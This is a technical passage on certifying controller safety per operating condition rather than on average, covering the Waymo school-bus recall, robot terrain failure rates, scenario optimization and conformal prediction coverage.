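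The cause was a software update. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With this release, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus and drove on to clear the road. Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July, so none of those miles were driven with the faulty release.

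Waymo installed a fix on all its affected cars between November 5 and 17 and filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on December 10. The report lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions. When Waymo announced the recall, it also cited its average record of twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, in a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

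The school district in Austin, Texas, kept its own count of violations using cameras on its buses. Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, cited 19 incidents there in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email to Waymo on November 24, and asked whether the company would stop driving while children travel to and from school, as the district had requested. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined to suspend service because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient. By late January the district's count had reached 23, and a spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that violations had continued after the recall. Schools in Atlanta recorded six violations.

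One of the later incidents had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, in clear daylight on a dry road, a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop.

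On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether an earlier recall solved the problem, and opening one doesn't mean NHTSA has found that it didn't. Reuters, in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a news site's account of the filing, says that NHTSA marked both its incident total and the manufacturer's count as confidential.

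Waymo replied that it had significantly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) adds that the company will answer NHTSA's questions and welcomes further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time. Eight months without a citation is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when cars meet few school buses. Some violations may also go uncited, because a citation requires someone to record the incident and decide to issue a ticket.

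None of these documents gives the number of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars encountered, so no one can compute a conditional violation probability. The first nineteen incidents in Austin would mean a failure rate of 10% if the cars had met 190 stopped buses by then, or 0.1% if they had met 19,000. The cameras on the buses don't provide this number because they record only the vehicles that fail to stop.

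The same gap makes it hard to judge how well the fix worked. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, and nearly a year then passed before the recall query. Most of the incidents could therefore have happened after the fix even if the rate per bus had dropped sharply. The cars did still sometimes pass stopped buses after the fix.

A comparison with human drivers would need the same denominator. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses, but the recall report doesn't give the rates. The January incident, in which five other vehicles passed the bus, suggests that the human rates may not be low.

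This case resembles the three-surface example, with school buses in place of ice, but differs in what is counted. In the example, V and V_k count the same event, a stop that is too long. Waymo's headline figures count crashes, so the cars could illegally pass every stopped school bus they met without affecting those figures, as long as they hit nothing. The case shows that a good overall record can coexist with a specific fault that the record doesn't measure. It doesn't show that averaging concealed a high crash rate near school buses, and nothing in the published record suggests that there was one.

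### Learned controllers, terrain by terrain

Experiments on learned systems can avoid these gaps because the researchers choose the conditions and count every run. Machine-learning researchers often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group of inputs where a model does worst, beside the average. For example, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020), Sagawa, Koh and colleagues trained an image classifier to tell waterbirds from land birds, using photographs in which waterbirds nearly always appeared against water. The classifier was right about 97% of the time on average but only 60% of the time on its worst group, waterbirds against land.

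Recent work on walking robots contains similar gaps. *Perceptive Behavior Foundation Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a single neural network trained to make a humanoid robot copy recorded human movements. The recordings don't specify where the robot should put its feet on a staircase, so the network also receives a grid of ground heights around the robot and has to adapt the movement to the terrain. Wang and colleagues tested five behaviours in simulation on eleven terrains (slopes, boxes and stairs), with 30 trials of each combination. The robot completed 94.0% of these 1,650 trials, as well as all 150 on flat ground.

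The table gives completion rates for each behaviour on all eleven terrains together and on three of the harder ones.

| Behaviour | All eleven terrains | 20 cm box | 10 cm stairs | 15 cm stairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dance | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Backflip | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cartwheel | 92% | 100% | 90% | 43% |
| Run | 82% | 60% | 73% | 30% |
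| All five | 94% | 92% | 93% | 75% |

The robot failed in 21 of its 30 attempts to run on 15 cm stairs. These attempts made up 1.8% of the trials but accounted for 21% of the failures. The average alone could not have ruled out failure in all 30.

The table also shows that breaking down the trials by terrain or behaviour alone can be misleading. The failure rate is 25% for all trials on 15 cm stairs and 18% for all running trials, but 70% for running on 15 cm stairs.

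Wang and colleagues put the uncertainty of a single 30-trial result at about ten percentage points either way. The 30% success rate for running on these stairs is also likely to be partly due to chance because it is the lowest result among 55 combinations. But even if we divide a 5% allowance for error equally among all 55, the data still support a failure rate above 40%.

The 94% depends on giving every combination the same number of trials. With the same network, a robot that only walked would fail in 0.6% of trials across the eleven terrains, and one that only ran would fail in 18%. There is no reason to expect users to ask for cartwheels as often as walking, so the overall figure is a poor predictor of how often a robot in service would fail.

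The robot fell in 2.4% of the terrain trials. In another 3.6%, which also count as failures, it stayed up but lost track of the movement it was meant to copy. If the safety constraint were "do not fall", the average violation probability would be 2.4%, and the completion rates in the table would not show which conditions were dangerous. All of these numbers come from simulation. Wang and colleagues also ran the network on a real robot, but to demonstrate the range of movements, not to measure failure rates. The stairs in the test were no higher than those in training, so an unfamiliar obstacle does not explain the low score for running.

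*Watch Your Step* (2026) reports a smaller gap for another humanoid controller, also in simulation. In a test of walking down a narrow corridor, the controller scored 89.2% overall, 99.5% on continuous ground and 74.2% on sparse ground, where there are few places to put a foot. The scores compare the distance the robot covered with the distance it would have covered at the commanded speed, and a fall counts against the whole distance, so they are not success rates. A score of 74.2% could mean that the robot fell in some runs or that it was a little slow in all of them, which would have very different implications for safety.

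Sometimes no single condition has a very high failure rate. *Motion Priors Reimagined* (2025) tested a controller for a four-legged robot on seven types of terrain in simulation, with 100 trials on each. The robot failed 100 of the 700 trials, or 14%. It had failures on every terrain, from 5 on a downhill slope to 25 on random boxes with high obstacles. The total would have been the same if the robot had failed every trial on one terrain and none on the others.

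## Certifying each condition separately

To rule out a high failure rate in a particular condition, testers can bound V_k directly for each region, using runs from that region. This gives a per-condition certificate, also called a stratified certificate. It applies the same binomial bound as a certificate for the average, once per region, but it needs more runs, and enough of them must come from each region.

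The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose the regions, and a limit ε_k for each, before looking at any results. Testers who draw a boundary around failures they have already seen can no longer treat those runs as a random sample of the region.
2. Draw runs at random within each region. On ice, the speed, slope and tyre wear should vary as they do among real icy stops. Runs on a single sheet of polished ice give a bound for that sheet only.
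3. Divide β among the K regions, usually in equal shares, and use the binomial bound with ε_k and β/K to find how many runs each region needs.
4. For each region that passes, certify that V_k is at most ε_k.

Each certificate is false with probability at most β/K, so the chance that one or more is false is at most β. This is true even if errors in different regions are related.

### The cost for three surfaces

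With a 1% limit on every surface and β = 0.001, the zero-failure formula gives

N_k ≥ ln(0.001/3) / ln(0.99) = 796.6.

Each surface therefore needs 797 runs without a failure, or 2,391 in all, compared with 688 for the average. Dividing β among the three surfaces adds only 109 runs to each test. Most of the increase comes from running a full-sized test three times.

Testers can avoid dividing β if they certify either all three surfaces or none. A false certificate then requires a surface with V_k above 1% to pass its own test, which has a probability below 0.001 with 688 runs. The three tests take 2,064 runs in total. However, one failure on ice means the team cannot certify dry road or rain either.

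The table compares the ways of getting a bound on ice. All of them assume no failures and β = 0.001.

| Plan | Runs | What the testers can certify |
|---|---|---|
| Random mix of surfaces | 688 | V ≤ 1%, with no useful limit on ice |
| Each surface separately | 2,391 | At most 1% on each surface |
| Random mix, continued until 797 stops are on ice | about 79,700 | At most 1% on each surface |
| Random mix, with the ice bound taken from the average | 69,075 | V ≤ 0.01%, so at most 1% on ice |
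| Random mix, plus separate runs on ice | 1,514 | V ≤ 1%, and at most 1% on ice |

The figure of 79,700 applies to testers who cannot choose the surface, for example because their data come from cars in ordinary service. They have to wait for ice, which occurs in one stop out of a hundred. They may stop testing at the 797th icy run, because that rule depends only on how many runs were icy and not on whether any failed. Testers using a simulator need to run far fewer stops. Even if the surface is generated at random, they can check it before running the stop and skip the surfaces they don't need.

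Deriving the ice bound from the average seems to take slightly less testing than waiting for ice, but it requires a controller that almost never fails in any condition. Even if engineers completely fixed the example controller's fault on ice, V would still be 0.135%, more than 13 times the 0.01% that this method requires. We would expect about 93 failures in the 69,075 runs, none of them on ice. When testers certify ice separately, failures on dry road don't affect the ice result.

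The plan with 1,514 runs is a compromise for a team worried about one rare condition. It uses 757 mixed runs and 757 icy ones, with β divided between the two tests. The mixed runs still bound the failure rates on dry road and in rain by ε/π_k.

All these numbers are minimums, and a good controller may need many more runs to pass. In rain, the example controller fails half as often as the limit allows, but it would complete 797 runs without a failure only 1.8% of the time. To give it a 90% chance of passing, testers would need about 7,000 runs in rain, with about 42 failures allowed. A controller that fails in 40% of icy stops is quick to catch, because its first failure comes within three icy runs on average.

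### A bound for any mix of conditions

If the limits hold in every region, then

V = Σ π_k V_k ≤ Σ π_k ε_k.

The weights add up to 1, so the right-hand side cannot exceed the largest ε_k. With a 1% limit on each surface, V is at most 1% whether ice makes up 1% of stops, 5% or all of them, so the testers don't need to know the weights. A certificate for the average weakens as the share of ice grows.

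The bound still assumes that the mix of conditions within each region stays the same. A certificate for "ice" based mostly on tests on level roads may not hold in a hilly town. The regions must also cover every condition the car meets. If 0.5% of stops are on a surface that nobody tested, such as loose gravel, the bound on V rises to about 1.5%, because the controller might fail on all of those stops.

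### Designing for every region at once

The per-surface tests above apply only to a controller that is already fixed. Designers can also build the regions into a scenario program by drawing N_k samples from each region and finding the design with the lowest objective value that satisfies the constraint for every sample. In the safety-margin example, where dry road needs x ≥ 1 and ice needs x ≥ 5, this gives a margin of 5 however rare ice is.

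To bound V_k, hold the samples from all the other regions fixed. Each of them then acts as an ordinary fixed constraint on the design, like a maximum brake force. What remains is a standard scenario program with N_k random samples from region k, so if the problem is convex, the probability that V_k exceeds ε_k is at most

Σ C(N_k,i) ε_k^i (1 − ε_k)^(N_k−i), for i from 0 to d − 1.

This bound is the same for every possible set of samples from the other regions, so it also holds when those samples are random.

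Schildbach, Fagiano and Morari (2012) make this argument in *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints*. They consider a design that must meet several constraints, each with its own violation level and samples. A typical case is a plan made in stages, such as a production schedule with a separate stock limit for each week.

Schildbach and colleagues assume that all the samples come from one distribution, whereas dry and icy stops come from different ones. Designers can easily remove this difference by treating the list of random numbers that a simulator uses as the random quantity, and having constraint k turn that list into a stop in region k. All the lists then have the same distribution, and the chance of breaking constraint k is exactly V_k. The confidence level applies to each constraint alone, so designers still have to divide β among the constraints to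 make all the bounds hold together.

With ten design variables, the three surfaces need about 2,430 samples each, or 7,290 in all. A scenario program for the average needs about 2,260.

### Support rank

A constraint often involves only some of the design variables, and then it needs fewer samples. Schildbach and colleagues define the support rank of a constraint as d minus the dimension of the largest subspace that the constraint leaves unrestricted whatever the sample. A constraint of the form aᵀx ≤ b, where a is fixed and only b is random, restricts the design in one direction, so its support rank is 1 even if the design has a thousand variables.

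They prove that a constraint with support rank ρ can supply at most ρ support constraints, the samples whose removal would change the solution. For contradiction, suppose there were ρ + 1. Removing each one in turn gives ρ + 1 new solutions, each better than the original and each breaking only the constraint that was removed. With the original solution, there are ρ + 2 points. As far as this constraint is concerned, they lie in a space of ρ dimensions. By Radon's theorem, any ρ + 2 points in such a space can be split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap. A point in the overlap satisfies every sampled constraint and leads to a feasible design better than the supposed optimum, which is impossible.

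The support rank can therefore replace d in the binomial bound. As a simpler rule, Schildbach and colleagues give

N_k ≥ (1/ε_k) [ln(1/β_k) + √(2(ρ_k − 1) ln(1/β_k)) + ρ_k − 1],

where β_k is the share of β given to constraint k.

Suppose one of the ten variables in the braking design matters on all surfaces, and each surface has three more of its own. Each constraint then has support rank 4, and the exact bound requires about 1,440 samples per surface, or 4,320 in all, instead of 7,290. This saving depends on the structure of the problem, which the designer can check, and requires no assumptions about the distribution. The car must also be able to detect which surface it is on to use different settings for each.

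An older method combines all the constraints into one. A scenario then consists of one dry stop, one wet stop and one icy stop, and the design has to pass all three. If at most 1% of such triples contain a violation, each V_k is at most 1%. Schildbach and colleagues object that this forces every constraint to meet the strictest of the limits, which is a serious drawback when the limits differ a lot. When the limits are equal and every constraint involves all the variables, however, combining the constraints takes slightly fewer stops, because there is only one certificate and β does not have to be split. The ten-variable design then needs about 2,260 triples, or 6,780 stops. With support rank 4, separate sampling is clearly better.

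Schildbach and colleagues also extend sample discarding to several constraints, with a separate allowance for each. The method for averages can let a designer discard every icy sample, and separate allowances prevent this. With a single design variable, a designer needs 1,040 icy samples before being allowed to discard one.

### Designs that are not convex

Neural network controllers rarely lead to convex problems. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Predictive Programming for Chance Constrained Optimization*, avoid the need for convexity by using one set of samples to choose the design and another to calibrate it. Their Mondrian version, named after the form of conformal prediction that calibrates each group separately, handles constraints that must hold within each of several classes of conditions. They look for a single design for all classes because the class may be unknown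 when the system has to act.

Let f be the amount by which a run breaks the constraint, for example how many metres too long a stop is, so that f ≤ 0 means no violation. The method first finds a design for which f ≤ 0 in a large enough share of the first set of samples, with all classes pooled. It then sorts the second set by class. For a class with n samples and a permitted failure rate δ, it ranks the n values of f from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the bound C_G. A new run from the class has f ≤ C_G with probability at least 1 − δ.

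This differs from a certificate that V_k ≤ δ in two ways. First, C_G may be positive. If C_G on ice is 12 metres and δ is 1%, the guarantee is that at least 99% of icy stops overrun by no more than 12 metres. This is useful to know, but it doesn't make the controller safe on ice. The design step pools the classes, so nothing in it is aimed at improving performance on ice. The method only measures how badly a class fares, and the designer has to act on the result.

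The second difference is that the method's 99% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new runs, so at δ = 0.01 it needs only 99 samples per class instead of 797. With 99 samples, C_G is the largest value observed, and if f varies continuously, there is a 37% chance that more than 1% of future runs will exceed it. Taking the largest of 797 values reduces this chance to about one in 3,000, which is the per-surface confidence used above.

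Zhao and colleagues also describe a version with a confidence parameter, based on a Hoeffding-type correction. It would need more than 40,000 samples per surface at these settings, although they note that other corrections are sometimes less strict. For a rare failure, counting violations in the second set and applying the binomial bound to each region needs far fewer samples.

They tested the Mondrian version on a simulated robot that had to come within a set distance of a target after five steps, with 90% probability and as little effort as possible. They divided the random disturbances into small and large. By their definitions, about 13% of cases count as large, or about 26 of the 200 calibration samples. A single bound for all cases held in 86% of the runs with large disturbances, while a separate bound for large disturbances held in 94% of them.

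The improvement is in the expected direction, but the test was small. Each percentage comes from 200 repetitions, so the 95% margin of error on the 86% is about five points, and the shortfall from 90% could be chance. The separate bound also achieved its coverage by being looser, while the robot's control inputs were the same.

Designing on one batch and testing on another is useful for large designs because the second batch needs 797 failure-free runs per surface regardless of how many parameters the controller has. A scenario program needs more samples as the number of variables grows. However, if the controller fails the test, the designer needs fresh samples for the next attempt.

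### Cheaper certificates and what they assume

A team can reduce the number of runs by setting looser limits in rare regions. Suppose it wants V ≤ 1% for the original mix and some limit on every surface, with as few runs as possible. The number of runs in a region is roughly proportional to 1/ε_k, and the region adds at most π_k ε_k to V, so the limits that require the fewest runs are proportional to 1/√π_k. For the three surfaces, these limits are about 0.78% on dry road, 2.5% in rain and 7.4% on ice, and they require 1,445 runs instead of 2,391. However, the guarantee on ice is weaker. The bound on V also depends on the weights again, and it rises to about 1.27% if ice makes up 5% of stops and dry road 86%.

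A larger reduction in test runs is possible if the conditions have a known order of difficulty. If the controller never fails more often in rain than on ice, or more often on dry road than in rain, then 688 clean runs on ice certify all three surfaces. Assuming such an order seems reasonable for braking distance, since less grip makes stopping harder. The assumption is much riskier for systems that have to recognise things, since a feature that ought to help, like the reflective strips in the dark-track tests, may not.

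Testers might instead assume that the failure rate changes smoothly. If they know that it differs by at most half a percentage point between neighbouring regions, they could certify one region at 0.5%, which takes 1,598 runs, and its neighbours' failure rates would be at most 1%. This saves runs if one test replaces three or more. However, failure rates can change abruptly, as the running humanoid's did between 10 cm and 15 cm stairs. Testers would need a physical reason to assume smoothness, since checking it by experiment would mean running the tests they hoped to skip.

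Another approach is to concentrate the runs where failures can happen. Testing only on ice already does this, and it cuts 79,700 draws to 797 runs. The same idea works within a region. If icy stops can fail only on slopes, and a tenth of icy stops are on slopes, then a failure rate of 10% on icy slopes means 1% on ice as a whole. Certifying 10% on icy slopes takes 76 runs. The result for ice as a whole depends on the assumption that no failures happen on level ice, which the 76 runs can't test because they are all on slopes.

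In *Efficient Scenario Generation for Heavy-tailed Chance Constrained Optimization*, Blanchet, Zhang and Zwart (2020) apply this idea to scenario programs. They construct a set of outcomes that contains the rare event and is not much more probable than it, then sample only from that set. In one problem with 15 variables, a violation level of 0.1% and β = 0.00001, this cuts the number of sampled constraints from over 200,000 to 2,000. The number stays bounded as the violation level gets smaller.

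The method requires random quantities with heavy tails of a particular mathematical form, and a way to sample from the chosen set. Blanchet and colleagues developed it for problems such as insurance losses, where the risk comes from large values and the tails are well studied. It does not apply to a software fault that appears only at one combination of speed and steering angle, because such a fault has no tail of this form.

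Constraint scaling also uses knowledge of the tail, but still uses ordinary samples. In *Reduced Sample Complexity in Scenario-Based Control System Design via Constraint Scaling*, Choi, Deo and colleagues (2024) consider constraints that are linear in both the design and the uncertain quantity, with a limit of 1. They tighten the limit to 1/s, where s is slightly above 1. They can then draw only as many samples as a violation level of ε^(1/s^α) would require, where α describes how fast the tail thins out and is 2 for a normal distribution and 1 for an exponential one. With normal uncertainty and s = 1.2, the sample size for ε = 0.1% falls from 7,992 to 969.

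In tests of the scaled program on a control problem with normal uncertainty, the violation probabilities stayed below the target, but the designs had worse objective values than the standard method's. At ε = 0.001%, the standard program found no solution within an hour, while the scaled one took about 65 seconds with s = 1.2. The later decision-scaling method by Choi and colleagues extends the idea to many nonlinear constraints and similarly reduces the number of samples, from 11,211 to 1,359 in one example. It requires a known tail index α and a constraint that grows in a regular way as the design and the uncertainty grow.

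The guarantee for both methods holds only in the limit as ε approaches zero, and a 1% limit on ice is not close to zero. With s = 1.2 and normal uncertainty, the scaled method would treat 1% as 4.1%, and the exact zero-failure formula would then require about 190 icy samples instead of 797. But for a single normally distributed quantity with mean zero, a design that breaks the stricter limit exactly 4.1% of the time would break the real limit about 1.8% of the time, nearly twice the 1% the designer wanted. The sample-size rule that Choi and colleagues use is looser than the exact formula, which helps offset such errors in their examples.

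Scaling also doesn't make icy samples easier to find, and it cannot extrapolate from dry road to ice. Within the ice region, it could help a designer reach a very low ε_k if the variation in grip has a tail of the right form.

### Multi-distribution learning

Regions often have something in common, so a controller that has learned to brake on dry road may need few extra samples to learn to brake in rain. Multi-distribution learning is the study of how much such sharing can reduce the number of samples needed. In the standard problem, a learner draws labelled examples from K distributions and looks for a classifier that does well on all of them. The results concern classification, so they apply to controllers only by analogy, where a wrong label corresponds to a violation.

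Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, find the number of samples needed when no classifier is perfect. The aim is to bring the worst-case loss over the K distributions within ε of the best that any classifier in a given family can achieve. Let d now stand for the family's VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. Learning each distribution separately takes on the order of dK/ε² samples. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm takes on the order of (d + K)/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do much better. Each additional distribution therefore requires about 1/ε² more samples instead of d/ε².

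The algorithm works like a game in which one player picks a classifier and the other picks the mixture of distributions on which that classifier does worst. The learner then draws more samples where they are needed. This is more efficient than drawing a fixed number from each distribution, because nobody knows in advance which distributions are hard.

One limitation for safety work is that the guarantee is relative to the best achievable result. If every controller in the family fails on a tenth of icy stops, the learner may return one that fails slightly more often than that. Another is that the algorithm returns a randomised classifier, which picks one of several classifiers at random each time. Zhang and colleagues prove that finding a single fixed classifier from the family can take on the order of dK/ε² samples, in which case there is no saving in samples.

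*Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) separates the samples needed for learning from those needed for testing. Its algorithm learns a classifier on an equal mixture of all the distributions. If the classifier's average excess error is at most ε, then at most half of the distributions can have an excess error of 2ε or more. The average doesn't show which ones, so the algorithm tests the classifier on each distribution, sets aside those that pass and repeats the process on the rest. The learning step shares samples between distributions, but each distribution needs its own test.

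When some classifier in the family makes no errors, the total number of samples needed is on the order of (d + K)/ε. The d/ε term is for learning, which is shared across conditions, and the K/ε term is for testing. The testing term grows as it does in the braking example, where each surface needs a number of runs roughly proportional to 1/ε.

Testing needs many more samples when there are errors that no classifier can avoid. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, the test has to distinguish an error rate of 25% from one of 25% + ε, which takes on the order of 1/ε² samples. The only alternative is to learn the distribution from scratch, which takes about d/ε samples. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that testing K distributions takes K times the smaller of these two numbers, so testing each one separately is the best strategy. If d is below about 1/ε, sharing samples gives no advantage,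 even for learning. The test in rain shows a similar effect on a smaller scale. A controller that never fails needs 797 runs to pass, while one that fails at half the permitted rate needs about 7,000 to pass reliably.

Suppose d = 1,000, K = 10 and ε = 0.01. If we ignore constants and logarithms, learning each distribution separately takes about 1,000,000 samples. With perfect labels, sharing reduces this to about 101,000, including 1,000 for testing. With a quarter of the labels wrong, the total is about 200,000, half of them for testing. Multi-distribution learning can therefore greatly reduce the number of samples needed to design a controller for many conditions, but the number needed to certify it still grows in proportion to the number of regions.

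## Marginal and conditional coverage in conformal prediction

Conformal prediction involves the same choice between guaranteeing an average and guaranteeing each condition. It turns a model's prediction into an interval, or a set of candidate answers, that contains the truth with a chosen probability. In the basic method, this probability is an average over all inputs, just as V is an average over all operating conditions. The theory also shows how finely one can divide the guarantee among groups of inputs before it becomes useless, if one makes no assumptions about the distribution.

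### Split conformal prediction

Suppose a car's computer predicts its stopping distance from the speed and the surface, and the engineers want an interval that contains the true distance in at least 80% of stops. The permitted miscoverage, α, is 20%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) sets out the four steps of split conformal prediction, the most common version of the method, for any model.

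1. Fit the model on one batch of stops.
2. Use it to predict the distance for n further stops, called the calibration set, and record the size of each error. Suppose n = 9 and the errors, in order, are 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 1.9, 2.2, 3.0 and 6.5 metres.
3. Take the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest error is 3.0 metres.
4. Give every new prediction a margin of that size. If the model predicts 31 metres, the interval runs from 28 to 34.

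The guarantee comes from ranking the new stop's error together with the nine old ones. If all ten stops come independently from the same distribution, the new error is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. The interval contains the true distance when the new error is among the lowest eight, which has a probability of 8/10. This holds even for a poor model, because its larger errors produce longer intervals.

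A smaller α requires more calibration data. At α = 10%, the margin is the ninth smallest error, 6.5 metres. At α = 5%, it would be the tenth smallest of nine errors, which doesn't exist, so the method returns an infinitely long interval. For a finite interval, the engineers need at least 1/α − 1 calibration points, which is 19 for α = 5% and 99 for α = 1%.

### Marginal, group-conditional and pointwise coverage

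Write X for the input, Y for the true value and C(X) for the prediction set. Researchers distinguish three guarantees:

- Marginal coverage: P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α, on average over all inputs.
- Group-conditional coverage: P(Y ∈ C(X) | X in group k) ≥ 1 − α, for each group k in a fixed list.
- Pointwise conditional coverage: P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α, for almost every single input x.

Each term has a counterpart in controller testing.

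| Conformal prediction | Controller testing |
|---|---|
| Input | Operating condition |
| Group of inputs | Region |
| Miscoverage (the set misses the truth) | Violation |
| Marginal miscoverage | V |
| Miscoverage in group k | V_k |
| Miscoverage at one exact input | Failure probability in one exact operating condition |
| Permitted miscoverage α | Violation level ε |

Split conformal prediction guarantees only marginal coverage. As Angelopoulos and colleagues point out, marginal coverage is a weighted average of the coverage in each group, so some groups can fall below the guaranteed level if others are far enough above it.

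The shortfall can be large in rare conditions. Suppose the model's errors are normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 metre on dry road, 2 metres in rain and 8 metres on ice, and the weights are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 as before. With plenty of calibration data and α = 5%, split conformal prediction gives a margin of about 2.3 metres on every surface. The interval then contains the true distance in 97.9% of dry stops, 75% of stops in rain and 23% of stops on ice, which gives the guaranteed weighted average of 95%.

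Mondrian conformal prediction fixes this by applying steps 2 to 4 to each group separately. The margins become 2.0 metres on dry road, 3.9 in rain and 15.7 on ice, with 95% coverage on each. Their weighted average is still about 2.3 metres, so protecting the three groups barely increases the average margin. However, the method needs more data, because each group requires its own 1/α − 1 calibration points. The engineers must also define the groups without using the calibration data.

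Mondrian groups, unlike the regions in a per-condition certificate, can depend on the true answer as well as on the input. For example, a camera system might need 95% coverage among objects that really are pedestrians, even though the true labels are unknown at prediction time. The method tests each candidate label against calibration examples of that label and keeps the labels that fit. If the calibration set has too few pedestrians, "pedestrian" goes into every prediction set.

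### Why pointwise coverage needs assumptions

If the surface were the only input, Mondrian calibration would give pointwise coverage, since each surface is a single input value. But speed varies continuously, so no calibration stop will have exactly the same speed as the next stop, and the data contain no direct evidence about errors at that speed.

Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that this difficulty cannot be overcome without assumptions about the distribution. As Barber and colleagues state the result, any method that guarantees coverage at every input for every possible distribution produces intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input whose exact value has zero probability.

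Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this by adding a rare spike to the distribution. For any speed x and any stopping distance y, even a kilometre at walking pace, there is a distribution in which one stop in a million happens at exactly speed x and takes exactly distance y, while all other stops follow the ordinary distribution. A method with pointwise coverage under every distribution must include y in its interval at x at least 95% of the time under this one. But a sample of 1,000 stops has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing such a stop. Otherwise it looks like a sample from the ordinary distribution, so the method must include y at least 94.9% of the time there too. Making the spike rarer brings this bound up to 95%. The same argument applies to every y, so the interval at x must be infinitely long on average.

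The theorem also implies that a method valid for every distribution is uninformative for every distribution with continuous inputs, including the smoothest. Such a method therefore cannot give short intervals when the distribution is smooth and long ones only when it is erratic.

Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, derive the result from classical statistics. Any prediction set corresponds to a hypothesis test of whether the point (x, y) fits with the earlier data, and the set contains every candidate value y that the test does not reject. Coverage of at least 1 − α means that the test rejects the true value with probability at most α. A more powerful test rejects more of the wrong values, which makes the set shorter.

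Tibshirani and colleagues measure the length of the prediction set at a speed x by how often it excludes a value drawn uniformly from the whole possible range. Pointwise coverage must hold for every distribution, including one in which stopping distances at exactly speed x are uniform over that range. Changing the distribution at a single speed of probability zero does not affect the earlier data, so the uniformly drawn value could be a genuine stopping distance, and the set may exclude it with probability at most α. The set must therefore contain at least a fraction 1 − α of the range on average. If stopping distances lie between 0 and 200 metres, a 95% guarantee at every speed needs intervals averaging at least 190 metres. Returning the whole range 95% of the time and an empty set otherwise would achieve the same coverage and average length without any data.

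This version of the argument also covers bounded outcomes, where an infinite interval is impossible, so the problem comes from requiring validity under every distribution. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that the textbook prediction interval for linear regression has exact pointwise coverage if the true relationship is linear with normal errors of constant variance. An engineer who trusts such a model can have a guarantee at every speed, but the guarantee depends on the model being correct.

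Random testing of a fixed controller has a similar limit. The controller might always fail at exactly 87.3 km/h and never at any other speed, and random tests would almost surely miss the failure. No amount of random testing can certify a failure probability below 1 at every exact operating condition unless the testers assume something about how failure rates vary between neighbouring conditions.

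### Coverage for every group above a minimum size

Since single inputs are too small to protect, Barber and colleagues consider the weaker requirement that coverage be at least 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a fraction δ of the population. With α = 5% and δ = 10%, coverage would have to be at least 95% in any tenth of the population, however it was chosen.

As with failure rates, keeping the average at or below αδ is enough, and running any marginal method at that stricter level achieves this (Barber and colleagues' Lemma 1). Protecting every group of weight 1% at α = 5% requires marginal coverage of 99.95%, and the method then needs at least 1,999 calibration points to return a finite interval. The table shows the result for the stopping distances with a large calibration set, and gives coverage in brackets.

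| Method | Dry road | Rain | Ice | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One margin, 95% overall | 2.3 m (97.9%) | 2.3 m (75%) | 2.3 m (23%) | 2.3 m |
| Separate margin for each surface | 2.0 m (95%) | 3.9 m (95%) | 15.7 m (95%) | 2.3 m |
| One margin, 99.95% overall | 15.7 m (over 99.9%) | 15.7 m (over 99.9%) | 15.7 m (95%) | 15.7 m |

The margin in the last row is large partly because it is the same in all conditions. Someone who knew the error distributions could reach 99.95% coverage overall with margins of about 3.5 metres on dry road, 6.6 in rain and 23 on ice. Weighted by how often each condition occurs, these average 4.0 metres.

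Barber and colleagues' Theorem 2 shows that no method can do essentially better than this. Let L(p) be the shortest average length that achieves marginal coverage p for someone who knows the distribution. If the inputs are continuous, any method that protects all groups of weight δ under every distribution has an average length of at least

min over c between 0 and 1 of [(1 − α)/(1 − cα)] · L(1 − cαδ).

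Setting c = 1 gives L(1 − αδ), the length needed for marginal coverage at the stricter level. Smaller values of c allow for methods that use slightly longer intervals but sometimes return an empty set at random. This randomization doesn't help in the stopping example, where the bound is an average margin of 4.0 metres. Separate calibration needs 2.3 metres because it guarantees coverage for only three named surfaces.

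A simple version of this theorem applies to controller testing. Suppose that the operating condition determines whether a run fails, and that the failing conditions have a total weight V smaller than δ. Then some region of weight δ contains all of them, and its failure rate is V/δ. The failure rate is therefore at most ε in every region of weight δ if and only if V is at most εδ.

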